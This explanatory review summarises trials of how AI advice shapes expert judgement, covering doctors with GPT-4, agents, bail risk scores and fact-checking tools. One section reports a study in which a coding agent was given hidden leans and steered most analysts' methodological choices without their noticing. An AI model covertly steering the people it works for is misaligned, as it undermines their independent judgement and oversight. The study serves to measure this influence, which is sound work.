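How much an AI's agreement should raise a radiologist's confidence depends on whether the two relied on the same information. In an invented case, half of the patients in a clinic have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and the AI also gives 75%. If the two had used unrelated information, she could multiply the odds and get 9 to 1, or 90%. If both were reacting to the same shadow, the AI's agreement would add almost nothing, and she should stay near 75%.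 The same radiologist can become too sure when the AI agrees with her about the shadow and, in another case, adjust her estimate too little when the AI has picked up something she missed.

The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist wasn't, while its uncertain predictions worsened radiologists' performance. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases on which it is confident and that radiologists read the rest, seeing its predictions only when they are unsure. The AI would decide some cases without a radiologist, as in the DeepMind system.

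### A chatbot that did better without the doctors

Language models could give doctors reasons in words and answer their questions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in training. Each had an hour for up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works, and the rest had only the reference works.

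The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the physicians who had no AI. Most of what the model could have contributed therefore never reached the physicians' answers. Without GPT-4's own score for comparison, the trial would have looked like a weak result for the model.

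The trial can't show where the model's advantage was lost. Physicians may have asked poor questions, skimmed the replies, or read good advice and rejected it. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Of the 19 points available per case, only four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. The rest were for listing plausible diagnoses with findings for and against each. A doctor with ten minutes per case may cut that list short, while a language model isn't under the same time pressure.

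*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that GPT-4 raised physicians' scores in a later trial on managing patients rather than diagnosing them, though the physicians took longer. Again, physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

### The AI's opinion before or after the doctor's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused Goh and colleagues' vignettes and scoring but changed how the doctors worked with the AI. Seventy US physicians used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's opinion first, while the other wrote down their own answers before consulting it. The AI could then mark where its analysis and the physician's agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The physicians could argue with it before giving a final answer.

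| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI consulted after the physician's own answer | 82% |
| AI consulted first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median about 90%) |

Physicians did better with either order than with conventional resources. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (p = 0.22), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026).

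Everett and colleagues had no separate group that worked without AI. The 75% is the average for the second group's answers before consulting the AI, so some of that group's improvement may have come from thinking about the case again.

These physicians revised their answers more readily than the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. After consulting the AI, they improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. This may be because they read a written criticism of their own diagnosis, which gave them a reason to reconsider, while the radiologists saw a flag beside a finding, which did not. Another difference is that Fogliato's participants were specialists reading images, while 97% of Everett's were internists reading text.

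When the doctor answered first, she pasted her answer into the same chat, and it unexpectedly influenced the AI's diagnoses even though the model had been instructed to ignore it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when she had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined the same influence in simulations without doctors, by giving models expert or misleading clinical comments before they answered. A second opinion from an AI is weaker evidence if the AI has already seen the first. A hospital could avoid this quite easily by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing her the analysis after she has answered.

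Physicians sometimes caught the AI's errors. In one case the AI stated that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. A rationale exposes this kind of error well because the physician can check the statement against a number on the same page.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

Unlike Everett's trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a preprint by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, separated good advice from bad, by planting errors. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three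 of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

Physicians offered sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9%, and those offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's recommendations were flawed, so if the sound ones helped both groups equally, the flawed ones lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the three cases they affected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

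The trial shows that physicians could still be misled by flawed advice after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group, or whether flawed advice was worse for physicians than no advice, because everyone could consult ChatGPT.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a possible remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, they also saw a red, amber or green light and an accuracy rating, which was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

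This is one of the few measures that have helped experts deal with wrong advice from a current type of model, but the two cues were shown together, and the light probably accounts for most of the benefit. The light is in effect a second opinion from three other models. Those models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into a good answer, but may be much less able to detect one that a model makes by itself, since they may well make the same mistake.

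A doctor can also rate a case correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee doctors rated breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model. When the estimate was wrong but the trainees had rated the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time, which a study that scored only the ratings would have missed.

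### A diagnosis, a list or the reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the AI's output matters. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from options. Every case had a short text and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

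| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy against no AI | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

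(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right. For the list, the last two columns refer to the first diagnosis on it.)

The group that saw step-by-step reasoning did best, 7.2 points ahead of the group that saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning group is compared with the list group, but hardly when it is compared with the diagnosis-only group, because radiologists in both of those groups repeated about 30% of the wrong diagnoses. Radiologists also didn't seem to judge the reasoning very closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis 94% of the time, slightly more often than when both were right.

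GPT-4 also gave better answers when it reasoned step by step. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 could account for up to five points of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's answer and explanation were right. It disappeared when they considered only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases in which help mattered most. Both analyses rest on few errors, because GPT-4 got only four cases wrong at 80% accuracy.

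The failure of the list is more surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses so that they don't fix on the first. Miller's evaluative AI applies a similar idea but leaves the options unranked, whereas this list ranked one option above the rest, and the radiologists often chose it. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options make a list look complete, so the reader stops looking for a sixth.

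### Citations that seem to support the answer

The newest of these trials comes closest to claim verification. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that searches guidelines and a textbook on skin disease, answers a multiple-choice question and cites supporting passages. Its answers came from the open model Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer with the passages, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

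The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of them did worse. Readers can also use the counts in the paper to work out what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing CORA | 73% | 52% | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA | 90% | 34% | 82.6% |

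The bottom row shows an acceptance rate of 90% and a recovery rate of 34%. CORA alone was right on 87.5% of these decisions. At that acceptance rate, the physicians would have needed a recovery rate of about 73% to match CORA's accuracy, so they did much worse than CORA alone, even though it had helped them a great deal.

Physicians' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought the passages supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, she switched to its answer 77% of the time if she thought at least one passage supported it, and 34% if she thought none did. When CORA was wrong and she had been right, she kept her answer in 8 of 23 decisions if she thought at least one passage supported CORA, and in 23 of 25 if she thought none did.

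A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it, as the inspector's remark about chlorine did. These physicians could review the basis of each recommendation, as the FDA's guidance asks, with the relevant sentences highlighted, but the evidence still misled some of them.

The physicians rated the passages after they had seen CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have rated the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the ratings without controlling them, and that the most worrying result comes from 23 decisions. They also had no group that saw the answer without citations, so it is unclear whether citations made wrong answers more persuasive overall. An experiment that paired right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and contradictory passages would settle this.

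### What expertise explains

The mammogram and aneurysm experiments support the idea that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. In both, readers could look for the disease in the image themselves. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) likewise found that doctors who were not radiologists relied more on an AI's reading and were more vulnerable to its errors.

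The evidence on clinicians' experience is more limited for language models. Years of experience made no significant difference in Everett's trial, and Spitzer's results were similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after getting a model's help, and the benefit did not differ significantly with seniority (p = 0.10). That study included no junior doctors and was too small to rule out a difference. Experience may also help less with a rare disease that a doctor has never seen than with routine mammograms.

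Another explanation is that expertise makes doctors reject good advice. The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave too little weight to an AI that performed better than most of them, and the physicians in Goh's study gained almost nothing from a model that outscored them. In Chanda's trial, when physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, their final answer was still wrong in 36% of cases.

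These two accounts are compatible, because a doctor who trusts her own reading will resist both bad and good advice, which would raise her recovery rate and lower her acceptance rate. The best counterexample is the mammogram experiment, in which very experienced readers corrected far more errors and accepted just as much good advice. This suggests that expertise can help doctors tell good advice from bad, rather than only making them more resistant to advice, at least when they can check the image directly. Trials would be more useful if they reported both rates separately for junior and senior doctors, but few do.

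The format of the AI's output also matters, though it is harder to say which part of it. Everett's physicians gained seven to ten points on the vignettes where Goh's had gained two, even though GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. The structured exchange in Everett's trial is a plausible reason. But 32% of Goh's participants had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% of Everett's, so Everett's physicians may have been better at using it. In Spitzer's comparison of formats, GPT-4's answers changed along with their presentation, which makes the effect of presentation hard to isolate.

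The results make most sense if the benefit of expertise depends on the format of the explanation. A doctor can use her knowledge to catch the AI's errors when the screen shows evidence she can check, such as the scan or the patient's temperature. A coloured patch gives her little to check, and she may accept a passage because it is on the right topic, even if it doesn't prove the claim.

### When judgement improved and when it got worse

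Clinicians did better with AI than alone when the AI was usually right and they engaged with its answer. This held for Everett's physicians, whether they consulted the AI before or after making their own assessment, for Spitzer's radiologists when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning, and for Chanda's physicians when it gave citations. Clinicians in Jabbour's study gained less from the normal model.

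Clinicians did not clearly improve when they could use a chatbot as they pleased (Goh), when they received probabilities that they underweighted (Agarwal), or when they saw a diagnosis alone or a ranked list (Spitzer).

Clinicians performed worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Explanations did not prevent this in Jabbour's study, and neither did training in Qazi's. Chanda's trial provides the clearest evidence because it compared the same physicians on the same questions before and after wrong advice. Their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. Uncertain advice also worsened performance in Agarwal's study.

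In the four language-model trials that also tested the model alone (Goh, Everett, Spitzer and Chanda), clinicians with AI did not outperform the model. They did worse than it in three, and in Everett's the difference could be due to chance. On accuracy alone, these trials are stronger evidence for giving doctors an AI than for adding a doctor to a model that could work alone.

### Written cases and planted errors

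Most randomised trials have used static vignettes rather than conversations with a patient, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A vignette presents the relevant facts already selected and in order, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to get them from the patient and may know things the AI is never told. Vignettes therefore remove much of what a person could contribute, and they suit a model that has learned from similar texts. This makes it hard to generalise the AI's lead over doctors from vignettes to a ward.

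Planting errors can also distort a trial's results by making flawed advice more common than it would be in use. In Qazi's trial, physicians received flawed advice in half of their cases. If each flawed recommendation lowers a physician's score by 28 points, the errors of a model that is wrong 5% of the time would lower the average by only 1.4 points, and its good advice could easily outweigh that loss. In Chanda's trial, where the errors were CORA's own, physicians gained about 16 points when it was right and lost about 18 when it was wrong. At those rates, CORA would help them on average if it was right more than 53% of the time.

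An AI's natural errors also fall on different cases than planted errors do. Physicians did worse on the questions CORA got wrong, even before they saw its answer, because some questions are hard for everyone. Many errors planted at random fall on cases that doctors would have solved. Each of these errors can lower doctors' accuracy more, but doctors are also more likely to notice it.

How often errors occur probably affects how hard doctors look for them. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, a kind of change that an hour-long trial cannot capture. They may have learned that the AI was usually right,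 or they may have started checking less carefully.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors whose patients had not. A program could not reliably distinguish the two sets of notes, which the paper presents as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. The result suggests that doctors did not copy wholesale, but the notes would also look alike if doctors had accepted a few wrong suggestions among many right ones. Identifying those errors from the notes would require an independent diagnosis for each patient.

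## Trials with analysts, judges and journalists

Researchers could score the clinicians in those trials because each written case had a known diagnosis. Many expert decisions can't be scored this way. For example, the claim that crime rose under a certain mayor may be true counting from one year and false counting from the next, and an editor could defend either starting year. If the AI picks one and the editor goes along with it, the AI may have decided the verdict, even though the verdict isn't wrong.

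### An agent with a hidden preference

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, report a trial by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that tested how often this happens to data analysts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

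The 50 participants practised causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to tell causes from coincidences. They analysed data on an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to roll it out or end it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code on request. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

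The analysis required four decisions on which competent people could disagree. The options in the table come from Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, and the percentages come from *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel.

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
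| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| Comparison method | Adjusted levels, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | 81% |

(Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed with how much the others changed over the same period.)

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set the agent's lean, meaning the option it would favour. Another flip set its lean on the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the leans. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

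### Measuring deference without a right answer

Acceptance and recovery rates do not apply here, because neither option is wrong. Counting how often people agree with the agent does not show how often they defer to it either. If 70% of analysts would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent said, and the agent always recommended it, those 70% would agree with it without deferring.

The coin flip solves this problem. About half of the analysts get an agent that leans towards yield per hectare, and the rest get one that leans the other way. If the agent has no influence, 70% of both groups choose yield per hectare. Agreement is then 70% in one group and 30% in the other, or 50% on average. But if 95% of the first group and 25% of the second choose it, the lean has probably caused the 70-point gap, since only chance otherwise separates the groups. With groups of equal size,

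agreement = 50% + (gap between the groups) / 2

Analysts in the trial agreed with the lean 86% of the time on the four decisions, a gap of 72 points. If nobody chose an option merely because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, analysts would have made the same choice under either lean, and they matched the lean half the time by chance. The 86% therefore overstates the agent's influence, though 72% is still very high.

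This method measures influence and leaves open whether the influence was good. A wise adviser and a glib one could produce the same gap.

### The four registered estimates

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four quantities to estimate. KIberblick reports that they filed the plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the plan offers less protection than usual against choosing an analysis to suit the data.

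| What the agent's lean might change | Effect in percentage points | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen on the four analytical decisions | +72 | < 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 | < 0.001 |

The last estimate concerns analysts who had already stated a preference when the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The agent therefore influenced people who already had an opinion, not only those without one. Fogliato's veterinary radiologists, who saw a flag but no argument, rarely changed their answers.

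The effect on the recommendation is much less certain. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it did not. With about 25 people in each group, that difference has a margin of error of roughly 27 points, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect of this size. The Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the *p*-value was 0.037 before adjustment for the participants' characteristics. It also reports that both values come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both values, and neither would then be below the usual threshold of 0.05.

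Analysts could also check the agent's advice at this stage by comparing their estimate of the productivity gain with the task's threshold of 3% to 4%. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. Suppose the programme raised yield per hectare by 6% and yield per operating cost by 1%. The choice of measure would then determine the recommendation. An exploratory analysis suggests that something like this happened. The options the agent favoured in the analytical decisions were enough on their own to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An editor who carefully checks a verdict against a figure may likewise miss that the AI chose how to calculate the figure.

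### Persuaded or going along

The trial does not show whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". They may have weighed the agent's argument and found it good, or they may have accepted the option because the agent was already doing the work and objecting took effort.

When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. They may have been persuaded, or they may have gone along with the agent and needed a reason afterwards. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they were probably paying some attention. The switching looks more like persuasion than going along, although people do give up mild preferences to avoid an argument.

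Researchers could test whether analysts are persuaded by the AI's argument or simply defer to the AI by keeping the side it favors the same and varying the quality of its argument. If analysts followed the AI as often when its reason was weak as when it was good, most of them would be deferring. An editor who finds one-sided arguments convincing needs to hear the other side, while one who defers needs more time or a stronger incentive to check.

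The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. Obozrevatel notes that the researchers deliberately strengthened the leanings to measure them, and that influence will vary with the person's views, the clarity of the task and the model's behaviour.

### Whether deferring was a mistake

TecnoAndroid objects that people don't give up their autonomy by following a convincing, methodologically sound argument. That seems right for any single decision. An analyst undecided between two good methods might take a colleague's advice because the argument for it was sound, and nobody would call that a failure of judgement.

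The analyst's own choice would not have been neutral either. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes researchers whose findings matched their existing beliefs. It also reports that AI agents assigned opposing beliefs drew different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data, partly because they preferred final analyses that fitted those beliefs. An analyst who defers to an agent may only be replacing her own bias with the agent's.

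The stronger objection is that an agent can push many analysts toward the same method. If ten teams each choose between two methods with even odds, they will all choose the same one only about once in 500 times. Otherwise, readers can see from the differing results that the method matters. If an agent recommends the same method to all ten teams and each follows it 86% of the time, they will all choose that method 22% of the time. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, although much of it came from the agent.

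Some of these decisions also involve values. Whether a cooperative should care more about yield per hectare or yield per unit of money spent depends on what its members want, and the analyst can ask them. Turner worries about analyses in which the code is correct but the author has barely considered the judgement calls. He proposes standing instructions that make the agent state each choice and explain why the analyst might decide differently. A claim-checking tool could similarly show how its verdict would change with another starting year, but the trial tested neither idea.

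The measure of deference also leaves out what the agent contributed. Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The 11 also had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused these differences.

Anthropic sells the agent it tested. The finding that experts defer to the agent without saying so is unflattering to the company, which makes a bias in its favor less likely, but its researchers also chose the task, the leans and the scoring method. A team with no stake in the result needs to repeat the study, ideally with agents from several companies.

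### Whose decision it felt like

In the questionnaire after the task, 52% of respondents said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who credited it with the leading role. Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the rest.

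Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their justifications. This is weaker evidence that the others were unaware of its influence than it appears, because participants were asked why they had made a choice, and people convinced by a colleague normally give the colleague's reason without naming the colleague. The ownership ratings are stronger evidence, but they concerned the recommendation, on which the agent's direct influence was uncertain. An analyst who compared her estimate with the threshold took that last step herself, so she could sincerely call the recommendation her own even if the agent had determined most of what went into it.

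The Transmitter describes a similar gap among estate agents who received property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the prices affected their valuations as much as they affected students' valuations. The students admitted this, while the professionals largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

A newspaper therefore can't learn how much its editors rely on an AI just by asking them. It could instead take archived claims for which two labels are defensible, choose by coin flip which label the tool proposes, and count how often the editors' verdicts match it.

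### A judge with a risk score

Bail decisions have a ground truth, but part of it is hidden. A judge may release a defendant until trial or impose cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit before being released. If the judge imposes bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have missed court or committed a crime without it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, dealt with this by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge received the recommendation of a pretrial risk score. The judge always made the decision, and the researchers scored it against what the defendant would have done without cash bail. An invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows why randomising helps.

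| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, no misconduct | 560 | 570 |
| No cash bail, misconduct | 140 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each contains about the same number, *N*, of people who would have behaved well without bail. The judge needlessly imposed bail on *N* − 560 of them without the score and on *N* − 570 with it. *N* is unknown, but it cancels out when the groups are compared. The score led to ten fewer needless bail decisions and ten more releases that ended in misconduct, so the total number of errors stayed the same. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

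In the actual trial, the score did not improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions. The judge may have ignored the score, or good and bad changes to decisions may have cancelled out. The first explanation would fit the conclusion of *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. However, the review also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to these aids.

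When Ben-Michael and colleagues tested algorithms as replacements for the judge, both the risk score and a large language model made worse decisions than the judge did. In the clinical trials that tested a language model alone, by contrast, the model usually beat the doctors. Ignoring an adviser does little harm if the adviser is worse than you are, so this judge's decisions may have been no worse for staying the same. Comparing the judge with an algorithm is harder than comparing the two groups, because an algorithm would release some defendants on whom the judge had imposed bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without it.

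These trials don't establish that judges resist AI better than analysts do. The score was a recommendation about one decision, whereas Claude Code argued for its conclusions and carried out the analysis. Accuracy in predicting misconduct also covers only part of what a judge decides. Judges can reasonably disagree about how many times it is worth imposing bail needlessly to prevent one crime.

### What journalists thought of an AI's fact-checks

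Fact-checkers' own labels involve judgement calls. In *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (IJCAI conference on AI, 2025), Altoe, Pinto and Pinto cite a comparison of two major fact-checking organisations that found very little agreement about which claims were accurate. They therefore count an automatic label as correct if it is within one step of the human one, so "true" is accepted when the fact-checker chose "mostly true".

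The system uses language models to turn a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five that assume it is true and five that assume it is false. For the claim that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying federal Covid unemployment benefits, one question is whether records show another state starting later. The system searches the web for each question, summarises the results and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified". A small classifier then counts the answers and picks one of six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true".

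By this lenient standard, the system scored 80% on political claims, and an earlier system scored 68%. A version with five labels scored 67% on a mixed set of 414 claims from three fact-checkers. As a baseline, a program that always answered "half true" would have scored 61% on the 539 claims used for training, because the labels on either side of it are common.

The user study measured journalists' opinions of the system. Altoe and colleagues recruited 103 journalists through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 93% of them had fact-checking experience. The journalists read a description of the process and rated it, then rated the system's output for five claims. About 62% rated the process's trustworthiness as high or exceptional, and another 31% rated it as adequate. In 60% of the ratings, journalists judged the AI's summary more credible and rigorous than one by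 a human fact-checker, and in another 21% they judged it equally so.

Those are favourable opinions from people who know the work, but the journalists gave no verdicts of their own, so the study has no measure of their accuracy and no acceptance or recovery rate. It doesn't show whether the system would help them reach a correct label or lead them to abandon one.

In 86% of the ratings, journalists judged that the summary supported the system's verdict adequately or better. Such support would be a fault if the verdict were wrong, and the system chooses the verdict before a language model writes the article that the summary condenses. Journalists judged the AI's summaries factually aligned with the human ones in only 67% of the ratings, so some may have judged a summary credible even though it disagreed with a colleague's account of the facts.

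Altoe and colleagues also meant the study to check for invented facts. But the materials for the five claims included only questions, explanations, summaries and verdicts, not the web pages a journalist could have checked them against. Several participants asked for clearer criteria for choosing sources and assessing their bias.

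## What users can do after the AI is taken away

An editor needs some ability to judge claims herself in order to overrule an AI. Most trials test people while the AI is available, but a few have taken it away and tested them again.

Three things can go wrong after the AI is taken away, and each takes a different test to detect. Suppose a newspaper's tool convinces a reader who blamed the water that the Millbrook pool closed because of its roof. If she blames the water again two weeks later, the corrected belief has faded, which researchers can detect by asking about the same claim again. If she remembers the roof but is no better at judging a claim about the library, she has not learned a skill. Showing that takes new claims and a comparison group that never used the tool. If an editor who could check such claims before the newspaper bought the tool has become worse at it, an existing skill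 has declined. To detect that, researchers need her score from before she first used the AI, and ideally the scores of colleagues who worked without it over the same months.

### Althea's two modes

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested for the first two outcomes with a fact-checking chatbot of the same name. Users can examine a claim in four ways. "Source" reports who published the claim and how reliable and politically slanted that outlet is. "Fact-Checking" looks for an existing verdict by professional fact-checkers. "Evidence" splits the claim into smaller questions and searches the web for answers, and "Controversial" collects arguments on both sides. A language model can then combine the answers, labeling the claim "supported" if every answer supports it, "refuted" if every answer refutes it, and "not enough evidence" otherwise.

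In Summary mode, the user sees a verdict first, with a short summary and its sources. For the claim that the language app Duolingo had apologised for calling the author J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson, Althea's verdict was "Supported". In Exploratory mode, the user picks one of the four methods, reads the findings, says what she thinks and moves on to the next. She gives her own verdict at the end.

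In the paper's sample conversation, Exploratory mode doesn't quite withhold the verdict as described. When the user said she distrusted the source of the Duolingo claim, Althea gave its own interim decision, "Not Enough Evidence", and then showed her that Snopes had rated the claim true. If other conversations went the same way, the two modes differed mainly in how soon the user saw an answer.

### Ten days without Althea

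The experiment had 961 American participants. The researchers randomly assigned 640 to Althea's Summary mode, its Exploratory mode or a control group that read unrelated news. They later recruited another 321, who checked claims on their own with any websites or tools they liked. About ten days afterwards, those who came back judged claims without Althea. Nobody had told them which of their earlier answers were right.

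| Group | First session | Ten days later, same claims | Ten days later, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary mode | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory mode | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Searching alone | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news (control) | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

For the two Althea groups, the first column mostly measures whether people accepted an answer they had just seen. The researchers checked Althea's verdicts on the ten claims after the experiment and found all ten were right, so users had few or no errors to correct, and the 84% is close to an acceptance rate.

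Much of the correction to people's beliefs faded. Among people who returned, the Althea groups led the control group by 26 or 27 points in the first session, but by only eight or nine on the same claims ten days later. The control group also lost nine points, although it had received no help that could wear off, possibly because claims feel more believable when people have seen them before, and six of the ten were false. Because the control group fell too, the lead over it is a better measure of fading than the Althea groups' raw fall of 26 to 28 points.

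Neither Althea group did better on new claims than people who had read unrelated news. This is the experiment's most reliable result, because the researchers assigned people to these three groups at random and similar shares of each group returned (67% to 75%). But the experiment could have missed a small benefit, because each difference has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The teaching was also brief, with a median session of 14 minutes. Exploratory users tried more of the methods than Summary users, but people who tried more were no more accurate ten days later.

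The Althea groups at least lost confidence as well as accuracy. Their confidence fell from about 4.4 to about 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the control group's 3.85.

### The self-searchers' 77%

Churina and colleagues conclude that the help that most improves accuracy immediately is the least likely to leave people able to check claims later. Their conclusion about Althea is well supported, but their conclusion that searching alone builds a lasting ability depends on a group they recruited separately, only 45.8% of whom returned.

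People who struggled may have been less likely to return. The researchers tested this by discarding the best-scoring 32% to 39% of the returning self-searchers, to make up for that group's lower return rate. The rest still averaged 63% to 67%, above the other groups, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The self-searchers who dropped out would have had to average 43% to 48% on the new claims to erase the lead entirely. They had scored 71% in the first session, compared with 76% for those who returned, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the lead.

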